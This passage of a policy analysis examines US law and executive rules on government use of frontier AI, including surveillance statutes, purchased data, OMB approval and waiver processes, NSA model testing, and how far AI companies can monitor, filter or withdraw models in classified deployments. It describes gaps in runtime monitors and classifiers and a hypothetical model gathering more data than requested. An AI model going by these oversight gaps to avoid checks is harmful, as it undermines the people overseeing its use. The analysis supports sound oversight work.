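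In June, two Senate committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. By its own terms, FISA is the exclusive authority for most electronic surveillance inside the country, so an order that tried to compel American companies would have a weak legal basis. But the executive branch has claimed an inherent constitutional power over foreign intelligence before, and an agency's lawyers could advise that surveillance under the order was lawful. A contract that permits "any lawful use" would give the AI company no better argument against that surveillance than the one those lawyers had already rejected.

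### Rules the executive branch writes for itself

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover, mainly collection overseas. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general, and they must use the least intrusive methods feasible. The order does not ban bulk collection. A president can amend it with a signature. According to a Justice Department opinion that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed in 2007, a president can also depart from an executive order without changing its text, so the published version may not be the one in force.

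The Pentagon's procedures under the order are in Manual 5240.01, which the department rewrote in 2016. They bind its intelligence components, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and unlike most of FISA they cover data the components already hold. Staff must tailor their searches to avoid returning irrelevant information about US persons. Each component needs written procedures for recording why someone searched unevaluated data for information about US persons. A senior official must approve any planned collection that would bring in a large or sensitive body of such information, and must consider extra safeguards.

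A conscientious lawyer could apply all of this to prompts. But the manual's main test is whether a search serves an authorized intelligence mission, and "find foreign influence among the protesters" would arguably pass. The manual also doesn't limit how many people an analyst may profile.

### Narrow words and cheap analysis

Officials can sincerely deny conducting mass surveillance while doing something most people would call mass surveillance, because the legal terms have narrower meanings than the ordinary ones.

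"Collection" is the best-known case. Under Pentagon rules from 1982, electronic data counted as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store millions of unread emails without having "collected" any. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, says the government still reserves the word for looking things up in its databases. This is out of date for the Pentagon's general intelligence rules, since the 2016 manual treats information as collected when a component receives it. The manual makes exceptions, including for web pages that an employee views without copying or using.

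In constitutional law, a "search" is an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy or on someone's property. Looking again at information the government lawfully holds is usually not a second search. One federal trial court disagreed about Section 702 data, holding in a decision unsealed in January 2025 that agents generally need a warrant to look through it for an American's messages. If higher courts adopted that reasoning, it would limit AI analysis more than any contract clause has so far.

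FISA defines a "query" of Section 702 data as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. The drafters were thinking of analysts typing in names and email addresses. But an analyst could instead have a model read a foreign target's whole mailbox and describe everyone who seems unhappy with the government. The answer would include Americans even though nobody had typed an American's name. Government lawyers might treat the request as a query of Americans' data, and they should, but the definition does not clearly require it.

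These gaps mattered less when analysis needed people. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about a tracking device that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Suppose an analyst needs four hours to turn one phone's movements and its owner's public posts into a profile. Profiling 10,000 protesters would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, and no office would spend that on a single march. Copies of a model running in parallel could finish in a day or so, which would make the profiling practical without any change in the law.

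Astral Codex Ten concedes that computers could already search for a name. But a dissident could avoid that search by not writing the name, whereas a model can search text by its meaning. The post imagines the government using a model to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* adds that models misread context, especially in languages other than English, and can mark the wrong people as threats. A person with a false score is in some ways worse off than one profiled accurately, and the rules on obtaining data don't help either person.

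Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that machine processing cannot by itself invade privacy, because sifting by computer keeps most private messages from any human reader. This is a good defense of a filter that selects a few messages for an officer to read. It is weaker for a language model, which writes the conclusion itself, so the officer may act on a profile without opening the messages behind it.

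### Data for sale

The largest gap concerns commercially available information. An agency can buy records from a data broker that it would need a court order to demand from a phone company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process or an emergency, but it doesn't bar them from giving many of those records to private buyers. It also doesn't cover most data brokers or the phone apps that supply them.

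Government lawyers maintain that *Carpenter* did not change this, because buying data does not compel anyone to hand it over. The Defense Intelligence Agency took that position in a 2021 memo to Congress. Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, wrote in a letter that Wyden released in January 2024 that he knew of no legal requirement for a court order to buy data that foreign adversaries and private companies could also buy. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded, so Astral Codex Ten is too optimistic about purchases when it describes the ruling as an enforceable exception for some phone location data.

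Moultrie's argument has some appeal, since it would be odd if a Chinese spy agency could buy a data set that the Pentagon could not. But the government, unlike a hedge fund that buys location data, can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The people in the data also have the same interest in privacy whether an agency buys their records or demands them. A court could extend *Carpenter* on that ground, if someone with the right to sue ever learned of a purchase.

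The intelligence agencies know how sensitive purchased data is. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence concluded, in a report declassified in 2023, that such data covers nearly everyone and includes facts that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. As issued in May 2024, the director's policy framework requires agencies to record where purchased data comes from and why they need it, and to identify "sensitive" data. That category includes large volumes of Americans' personal information and data that reveals patterns of life, political views or health. For sensitive data, agencies must restrict access and consider safeguards such as a written justification for each search about a US person.

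The framework does not require a warrant or limit the volume of data, and the director can withdraw it. It also applies only to the intelligence community, which excludes most police work, so ICE or a city police department could buy the same location records without following it.

In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026, Wyden and several cosponsors introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. A critical essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) describes it as largely a repackaged version of a 2023 bill, which would also have restricted purchases. In November 2026, civil society groups were still asking Congress to close what they call the data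 broker loophole. Montana closed it for its own police in 2025, but state law does not bind federal agencies.

### Soldiers as police, and autonomous weapons

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Courts have mostly applied it to soldiers who arrest, search or give orders to civilians. Other statutes let the military lend equipment to the police and pass on information gathered during ordinary operations. If a military analyst used a model to identify protesters and sent the list to the FBI, the government would probably call it indirect support. The act does not cover the FBI, ICE or National Guard troops under a governor's command, and the president can avoid it by invoking the Insurrection Act. It does little to limit what an AI model may analyze, because it is not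 a privacy law.

For weapons, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires testing and, for many of them, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the setting.

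Most military uses of frontier models may fall outside the directive. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that armed forces already use AI to generate targets and support decisions in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. If a model proposes the targets and an officer approves each one, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive.

The directive is also only department policy. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but it also means OpenAI's contract limit on autonomous weapons could change every year.

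### The reply that mass surveillance is already illegal

OpenAI has argued that its Pentagon contract can rely on existing law because that law "heavily" restricts domestic surveillance by the department. This is partly right, since an agency that tapped Americans' phones in bulk inside the country without court approval would be committing crimes. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015, and authorizing it again would take another act of Congress.

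The best support for the reply is the Privacy Act of 1974, which the debate has mostly ignored. The Act forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, and Congress did not let agencies exempt their files from this provision. The provision covers use as well as collection, however the agency got the data. A Pentagon office that had a model write profiles of peaceful protesters would probably violate it. However, the provision has an exception for records pertinent to "an authorized law enforcement activity", which courts have often read broadly, so the FBI could defend the same profiles more easily.

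| Rule | Who can change it | Does it cover analysis of data already held? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Courts, or a constitutional amendment | Rarely |
| FISA | Congress | Only queries of data collected under Section 702 |
| Privacy Act | Congress | Yes, for records of protest and speech |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | Probably not |
| Executive Order 12333 | The president | Through the procedures it requires |
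| Manual 5240.01 | The defense secretary and attorney general | Yes, but any authorized mission may be enough |
| Framework on purchased data | The Director of National Intelligence | Yes, for sensitive data |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | No, it covers weapons |

The statutes most strongly restrict intercepting communications and keeping files on people's protest activity. Most limits on analyzing other data, and all limits specific to autonomous weapons, are policies that the executive branch can revoke.

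In June, NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance", less than 20 months after Biden signed the memorandum. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The replacement bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which forbids almost nothing new, since an official can lift the ban on unauthorized surveillance by authorizing it. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. The privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

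Even when a statute limits an agency, government lawyers decide what the limit means, at least until a court intervenes. After the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the president could order bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without a warrant. Other officials threatened to resign over the program, but it continued for years under changing legal justifications. Judges have often dismissed challenges to secret surveillance because the people suing could not prove that the government had watched them. Under an "any lawful use" clause, an AI company would have had to let the government use its model for that program as long as the program had legal approval.

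### Limits in the pending defense bill

The 2026 defense act, already in force, gives Congress more access to information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. It also requires intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of their AI, among other qualities, but neither provision forbids any use.

The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 could change what "lawful use" permits. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed drafted what they call the first statutory framework for the Pentagon's AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its version of the bill on June 10. The weapons provisions, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it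 down. Systems would also have to keep records of how they selected targets, which investigators could use after a bad strike. AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though it could still help choose nuclear targets.

The surveillance provision is shorter and potentially more important. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) summarize it as a ban on Defense Department use of AI for "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people reasonably believed to be in the United States. The ban would protect the foreign student at the protest as well as citizens, and it would apply to analysis even if the department had bought the data lawfully.

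The ban's weak point is the word "warrantless", which is ambiguous here because no court issues warrants for reading data that an agency already owns. The ban could stop such profiling altogether, or the department's lawyers could argue that it covers only activities for which the Constitution already requires a warrant, which would again exclude purchased data. Liang reports that other Democratic senators' proposals were more specific about domestic surveillance. The ban would also apply only to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or ICE.

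Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would deny funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that would need a warrant if police did it. This wording probably would not cover purchased data either. But the amendment would also deny funds for surveillance that violates the Privacy Act or the Pentagon's privacy directive "as in effect on the date of the enactment", so later changes to the directive would not affect the ban.

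The full House has passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's text had cleared only the committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House version defers much more to the Pentagon, with a provision that directs it to review its own policies on autonomous weapons and AI targeting (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text in November, so the Senate's prohibitions could become law, be reduced to a review or be dropped.

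## Approval before use begins

Statutes set few limits, so much depends on what an agency checks before anyone uses a model. For most federal agencies, these checks come from two OMB memoranda issued on April 3, 2025: M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Neither covers national security systems, where many of the disputed uses would happen.

### The checks at an ordinary agency

Suppose a federal police agency wants a frontier model to read tips from the public and rank the people named in them for investigation.

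The first check takes place during the purchase. Under M-25-22, officials initially determine whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk. For a general-purpose model, this is partly a guess because nobody yet knows how staff will use it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors have trouble telling when in the purchasing process the risk assessments are due.

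A later rule adds terms for language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to start writing those principles into their contracts. Agencies must also give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, such as politically slanted ones. The rule covers the content of a model's answers but not what officials use the model for, so it does not give an analyst a way to report a colleague who is using it to profile protesters.

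The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency buys or builds technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment explains what data the system holds, why the agency needs it and who can see it. An agency that connects a model to a database it already runs may decide that the database's existing assessment still covers the system with the model added.

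The agency must then decide whether the use is high-impact. M-25-21 replaced two Biden-era categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with this one, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. The tip-ranking tool should qualify because its ranking affects whom agents investigate. But the agency makes that decision itself, as DHS did when it removed ELITE from the category.

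If the use is high-impact, the agency must meet OMB's requirements on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. It must also train the operators, build in a fail-safe, consult users and the public, and have someone independent of the project review the tool.

Finally, the agency lists the tool in its yearly inventory. The inventory must include tools still in development, so the public could in theory learn about the tip-ranking system before the agency starts using it, but a listing is not an approval. OMB also forbids agencies to withhold an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

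The form requires little detail about a deployed high-impact tool. The agency picks from set answers on whether it did the testing, the impact assessment and the independent review. It has to describe the potential impacts in its own words, but the form has no field for test results, so a reader can learn that the agency tested the tip-ranking tool but not how often the tool ranked the wrong person first.

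### Waivers, pilots and exempt uses

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the high-impact safeguards for a specific tool. The officer must first assess the tool's risks and find in writing that the safeguard would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easy to interpret broadly, because a police agency could call almost any investigation critical.

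The officer has 30 days to report the waiver to OMB, which doesn't have to approve it. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification. If the tool is secret, the agency must still publish how many such tools have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. These are good disclosure rules, but they rely on an official with mixed duties. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer to "champion" its AI goals, and the same officer decides when a safeguard is enough of an obstacle to waive.

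M-25-21 lets an agency pilot a high-impact tool without all the safeguards, and without a waiver, if the trial is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer keeps track of it. The inventory's questions about safeguards apply only to "fully deployed" tools, which may explain why ICE's entries on safeguards disappeared when it moved its license plate reading tool back to "pilot".

Agencies can also report 20 common tasks as grouped entries. The list includes writing first drafts, sorting incoming email, searching an agency's own information and "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report". A detective who asks a model to condense a 300-page case file is arguably doing the last of these. A high-impact use on the list still needs its own entry, but someone first has to notice that the summary will influence whom the police arrest.

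Basic and applied research is mostly exempt from the inventory too. The exemption ends if the AI significantly influences a decision about an individual or the agency has approved moving it into operations.

| Kind of use | In the public inventory? | High-impact safeguards under OMB's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed high-impact tool at a civilian agency | Yes, with answers about safeguards | Yes, unless waived |
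| High-impact pilot at a civilian agency | Yes, without those answers | Where practicable |
| Drafting or summarizing with a commercial product | As a grouped entry | No, if the agency judges the use low-impact |
| Ordinary Defense Department office system | No | Yes, if the use is high-impact |
| National security system | No | No |

The Defense Department publishes no inventory of its AI uses, but OMB exempts only the intelligence community from the requirement to report waivers. The department would therefore have to disclose a waiver for an ordinary personnel system even though it never had to list that system.

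The intelligence exemption also covers some law enforcement offices. By law, the intelligence community includes DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the intelligence elements of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Whether a tool appears in the FBI's inventory can therefore depend on which part of the bureau uses it.

### National security systems

From October 2024, national security systems had their own approval rules. The framework that accompanied Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* required agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses and to train their staff. It also stated that every federal use of AI would fall under either the framework or OMB's rules.

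NSPM-11 rescinded the framework on June 5, 2026, and ordered a replacement policy by September 3 that would match OMB's civilian rules as far as "appropriate". No replacement appears to be public. One may exist in secret, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date. Some older documents remain in use, such as the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and the intelligence community's ethics principles, but NSPM-11 directs agencies to revise their guidance to fit the new policy.

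NSPM-11 also allows waivers, but these let an agency keep working, for up to a year at a time, with a company that the memorandum would otherwise exclude, while OMB's waivers excuse an agency from a safeguard. The agency's head must report each NSPM-11 waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The White House calls for "enhanced oversight" of these waivers but doesn't say who would do it.

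The rules on computer security are much firmer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires national security systems to meet cybersecurity standards at least as strict as those for other federal systems. ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, has also issued *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), which gives guidance on handling classified and other controlled information with AI tools. These rules matter because a leak from a model that has processed intelligence files could be disastrous. But a security review, which checks whether outsiders can get in, doesn't establish whether an analyst with a valid password should be asking for a list of people at a protest.

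NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security work, due in early October. It requires publishing them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn which tests a model must pass before an intelligence agency uses it.

### What auditors found when they checked

Audits of older tools indicate how agencies behave when the rules require a step before use and nothing physically prevents them from skipping it.

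In September 2023, the DHS inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data from commercial suppliers and used it without the approved privacy assessments that the law required. The auditors blamed weak controls at the three agencies and the failure of the department's Privacy Office to enforce its own rules. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

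The report made eight recommendations. ICE rejected the one to stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, saying the data produced investigative leads. According to the news outlet 404 Media, ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data after all. Stopping ended the immediate breach but created no safeguard against another, and in September 2025 the outlet reported that ICE was buying a new tool for tracking phones.

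The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined training in another report that month. The report covered seven law enforcement agencies in DHS and the Justice Department that used outside facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven started using the services without requiring training in facial recognition. Agencies with usable records counted about 63,000 searches, and staff ran about 60,000 of those while their agency had no training requirement. By April 2023, only two of the seven had introduced one.

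Of the 196 FBI staff who had used one of the services, 10 had completed the training. Bureau officials had told colleagues that the training was mandatory for certain staff, but the bureau only recommended it. On OMB's current form, an agency selects an answer to whether it has "established sufficient and periodic training". The FBI could have answered yes because a course existed, even though few of the users had completed it. GAO made ten recommendations, and both departments agreed with them.

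In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general published a broader audit, ordered by Congress, of how the FBI and the DEA were bringing AI into their intelligence work. The FBI had set up an AI ethics council to review proposed uses. But the auditors described suppliers who built AI into commercial software, sometimes without disclosing it. An approval process that begins when someone proposes a new use will miss AI features added through software updates.

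The DHS inspector general found in January 2025 that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance but had not effectively carried out its AI strategy. The department also had trouble correctly identifying its AI uses and needed to do more to ensure they complied with privacy and civil rights rules. It agreed with all 20 recommendations. Two months later, it began laying off most of the staff of its civil rights office, which would have done some of that work.

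An auditor closes a recommendation after seeing evidence that the agency has acted, not when the agency agrees to act, and the closure reflects only the auditor's judgment at that time. The audits covered only a few programs in two departments, and auditors often choose programs that someone is already worried about, so the failure rate elsewhere could be lower. But the FBI's unfinished work on its high-impact AI tools suggests that the problem extends beyond old technology.

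In the location data and facial recognition cases, agencies made purchases and ran searches even though required documents were missing. Agencies could easily fix this by refusing to create a user's account until the privacy assessment and the user's training record are on file. A lazy or rushed official would then have to do the paperwork to get the tool. This would not stop an official willing to write a false assessment, but the audits mostly found people who had not written one.

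### Mythos arrived before the rules

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. It called the program Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access, including the NSA, which was not among the 12 that Anthropic had named. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

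The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, was not initially given access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed it on the model, and the Commerce Department's CAISI was reportedly already testing it, according to Axios. CISA got full access around June 10. At that point the White House cyber director's office had set no clear parameters for CISA's use of the model, an anonymous official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Technology leaders at other agencies had complained privately that the office had not properly briefed them on using the model to scan for vulnerabilities.

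CISA had good reasons not to wait. If attackers could soon have similar models, each week of delay left flaws open. CPO Magazine describes anonymous reports that a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government software and had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. Scanning the government's own code is one of the least troubling uses of such a model because it requires little personal information. But a list of unpatched flaws in federal systems is itself dangerous, so someone should decide before the scan begins who may see it.

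In mid-June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos 5, and the company pulled back their release. Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, also lost access to the model. A US official told a journalist at The Economist that the teams' authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing. If so, they had been testing classified networks with a model they were authorized to use through a company's early-access program. Senator Mark Warner had said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", apparently after misunderstanding a description of this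 work.

NSPM-11, issued only weeks earlier, directed agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could cut off a model they depended on. In this case, the government's own export decision cut off access. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos "on an experimental basis", according to New York Times reporting described in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). It was using them partly to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding such weaknesses is a fair test of the model, but it is also the first step of a hacking operation.

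### The voluntary testing program

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a more formal way for the government to see new models. It gave officials 60 days to design a two-part program.

The first part is a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The government tells developers the results only "as appropriate". Under the second part, a developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

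The program is therefore only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of technology, wrote on X, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The label alone might have little effect, but a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse the access that goes with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

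In August the White House told developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leaving them out is harder to justify on security grounds than on practical ones, since a developer can't withdraw such a model after release. But the government will be able to download it too.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that month, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model on the company's own servers, running a copy inside a government network or receiving it for security tests. The differences matter for oversight because a company can end access to its own servers on the agreed date but has much less control over a copy on a classified network.

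CAISI's standing agreements with five companies continue alongside the NSA's program. In May, before the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). The order gave the NSA the main decision and Commerce, through NIST, a consulting role.

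CAISI is also small. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the large technology companies. In June a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports are right, the public stopped seeing the results of civilian tests in the same month that the main cyber tests became classified.

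### From testing to use

An agency that receives a model for testing will be tempted to keep using it afterward, because its staff have learned how it works, the security review is done, and it may be better than anything the agency has bought.

The word "use" in the executive order is the only public text that might prevent this. The order makes early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on several subjects, including confidentiality, insider risk and "use". An agreement under the program could therefore restrict the government to testing, but the order doesn't require that restriction, and no signed agreement is public. The order also doesn't require agencies to delete a model or close their accounts when the 30 days end.

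Other parts of the same policy encourage use. The order directs DHS to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models "where appropriate", so the same label identifies models for testing and for distribution. NSPM-11 calls for national security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay", and for models that agencies have adapted to be available for several missions where possible. The White House's acceptable reasons for keeping an excluded supplier include both "test and evaluation arrangements" and "operational imperatives", so an agency might be able to move from testing a model to using it in operations under the same exception.

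The danger that testing will turn into operational use is greatest at the NSA, because it both tests models and has a use for them. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that work that takes days or weeks will go "much faster". A realistic test of a model on that work would use real intelligence data, which can include Americans' messages. Once an analyst acts on an answer from such a test, the model is in operational use, even if the agreement classes it as testing.

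Kosiba said that humans would "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complies with the law. This is sensible, but those humans would work for the NSA and would check a use after it had begun.

CAISI has less reason to drift from testing into operational use, because it belongs to a standards institute and doesn't investigate suspects or attack networks. But it does share its work with other agencies. In November 2024, its predecessor set up a task force on national security testing that included the Defense Department and DHS. CAISI also receives model versions with reduced safeguards, which are the ones an operational agency would most want to keep. NIST has announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders can't tell whether these versions may leave the institute.

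A few simple terms in the testing agreement could keep testing separate from use. The agreement could set an expiry date for accounts, keep real intelligence files out of the tests unless a named official approves them, and require a new decision before anyone uses the model for a mission. An emergency exception could let defenders patch a serious flaw without waiting. The NSA may already work this way, but no public rule requires it to.

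## What the company can see and stop

Once an agency starts using a model, whether the company that made it can notice misuse depends mostly on whose computers run the model, even though the company knows the product and wrote some of the limits on its use.

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers that a server loads to answer prompts. Whoever runs the server can save each prompt and answer, install a classifier that blocks some requests, replace the file with a newer version, or switch the model off. A company that hands over the file and doesn't run the server can do none of this. It can influence the model's behavior only through earlier training, which may include a tendency to refuse certain requests, and it may never learn whether the model refused anything.

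### Four kinds of deployment

| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who can block a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | The company, though its privacy terms may stop it from reading them | The company | The company |
| A partner's cloud | The partner or its cloud provider | The partner, using versions the company supplies | The partner, or the company if the partner runs its filters |
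| A classified network | The agency and its cleared contractors | The agency, which tests each new version | The agency, or the company if the contract lets it run filters there |
| A device in the field | The unit that has the device, if the device keeps logs | Whoever services the device | Nobody outside the unit |

These are the usual arrangements, and a contract can change most of them. In every case the model itself may also refuse.

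Different organizations can control products that share the ChatGPT name. OpenAI runs the ChatGPT service that the public uses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version for the Pentagon's own AI platform in February. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing. Because the Pentagon owns the platform, it can decide who logs in and which suppliers' models are available.

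The company has the least control over a model that runs on a device in the field, such as a drone or a laptop on a ship. If the device works without a network connection, its copy of the model can keep running after the contract ends.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how their models run on classified systems, and the two descriptions are nearly opposite.

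The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the August 27 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the national security version, the second layer is only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change an answer. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

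The order does not identify anyone who reads the scores. Pentagon staff or a contractor may review them daily, or they may go unread.

Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related appeal, that once Claude is running on a partner's platform for military operations, the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It can influence the model only before deployment. It can't patch the model afterward, as a software company would, because changing a deployed model means training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then have to test. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model was gathering more information about Americans than analysts had asked for, it could warn the Pentagon but could not fix the copy in use.

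Anthropic had a strong motive to say it was powerless, because the Pentagon claimed it could sabotage military operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company denied having any kind of "kill switch". Much of the evidence came from a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business. But few other public claims about military AI have survived a comparable test. The government had an equally strong motive to prove the company wrong, and it runs the systems in question. It offered no evidence against the declaration and eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

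### OpenAI's account of its safeguards

OpenAI says it kept much more control in its February 2026 agreement. The models run only in the cloud, and the company has "full discretion" over the safety stack. OpenAI runs the classifiers and can update them. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

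If this is accurate, OpenAI has a power that Anthropic lacked. A classifier could block an analyst's request to profile protesters even if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved it, and OpenAI could make the classifier stricter the next day.

A classifier can only analyze the text of a request, but whether the request is legal often depends on other facts. For example, a list of phone identifiers doesn't show which owners are Americans. The contract permits foreign intelligence work, so OpenAI can't block every request to track someone. It has to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones that may be worded identically. It will block some requests it should allow and allow some it should block. Someone has to review the flagged prompts, but OpenAI has not said whether its cleared researchers see them, or whether those researchers may discuss them with executives who have no clearance.

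The company's argument about weapons has a similar gap, because cloud-only deployment makes a fully autonomous weapon less practical but not impossible. The company says such a weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning the weapon itself or a computer near it, and that a cloud-only agreement excludes edge deployment. A drone that must pick targets while an enemy jams its radio would need a model on such a device. But a model in the cloud could pick targets for a drone that stays connected, so the contract's wording still matters.

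Outsiders can confirm little of OpenAI's account. The released contract papers support its statement about engineers, but the government redacted the section on oversight. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle uncovered is unresolved. No public document shows what the classifiers block on the classified network, whether the Pentagon can have them loosened, or how many safety researchers have security clearances.

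Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in mid-February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work. Those deals covered unclassified systems. OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". Both could be true, since a company can remove some guardrails and keep others, but a reader can't tell from the phrase "safety stack" how many remain.

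The Pentagon could settle part of this by giving an outside tester with a security clearance an ordinary analyst's account. The tester would submit a few hundred forbidden requests along with similar permitted ones, and the Pentagon would publish how many of each the system stopped. Publishing only the totals would reveal no operations and little that would help anyone evade the classifiers.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

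A company that can't see how its model is being used has to ask someone who can, as Anthropic reportedly did after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

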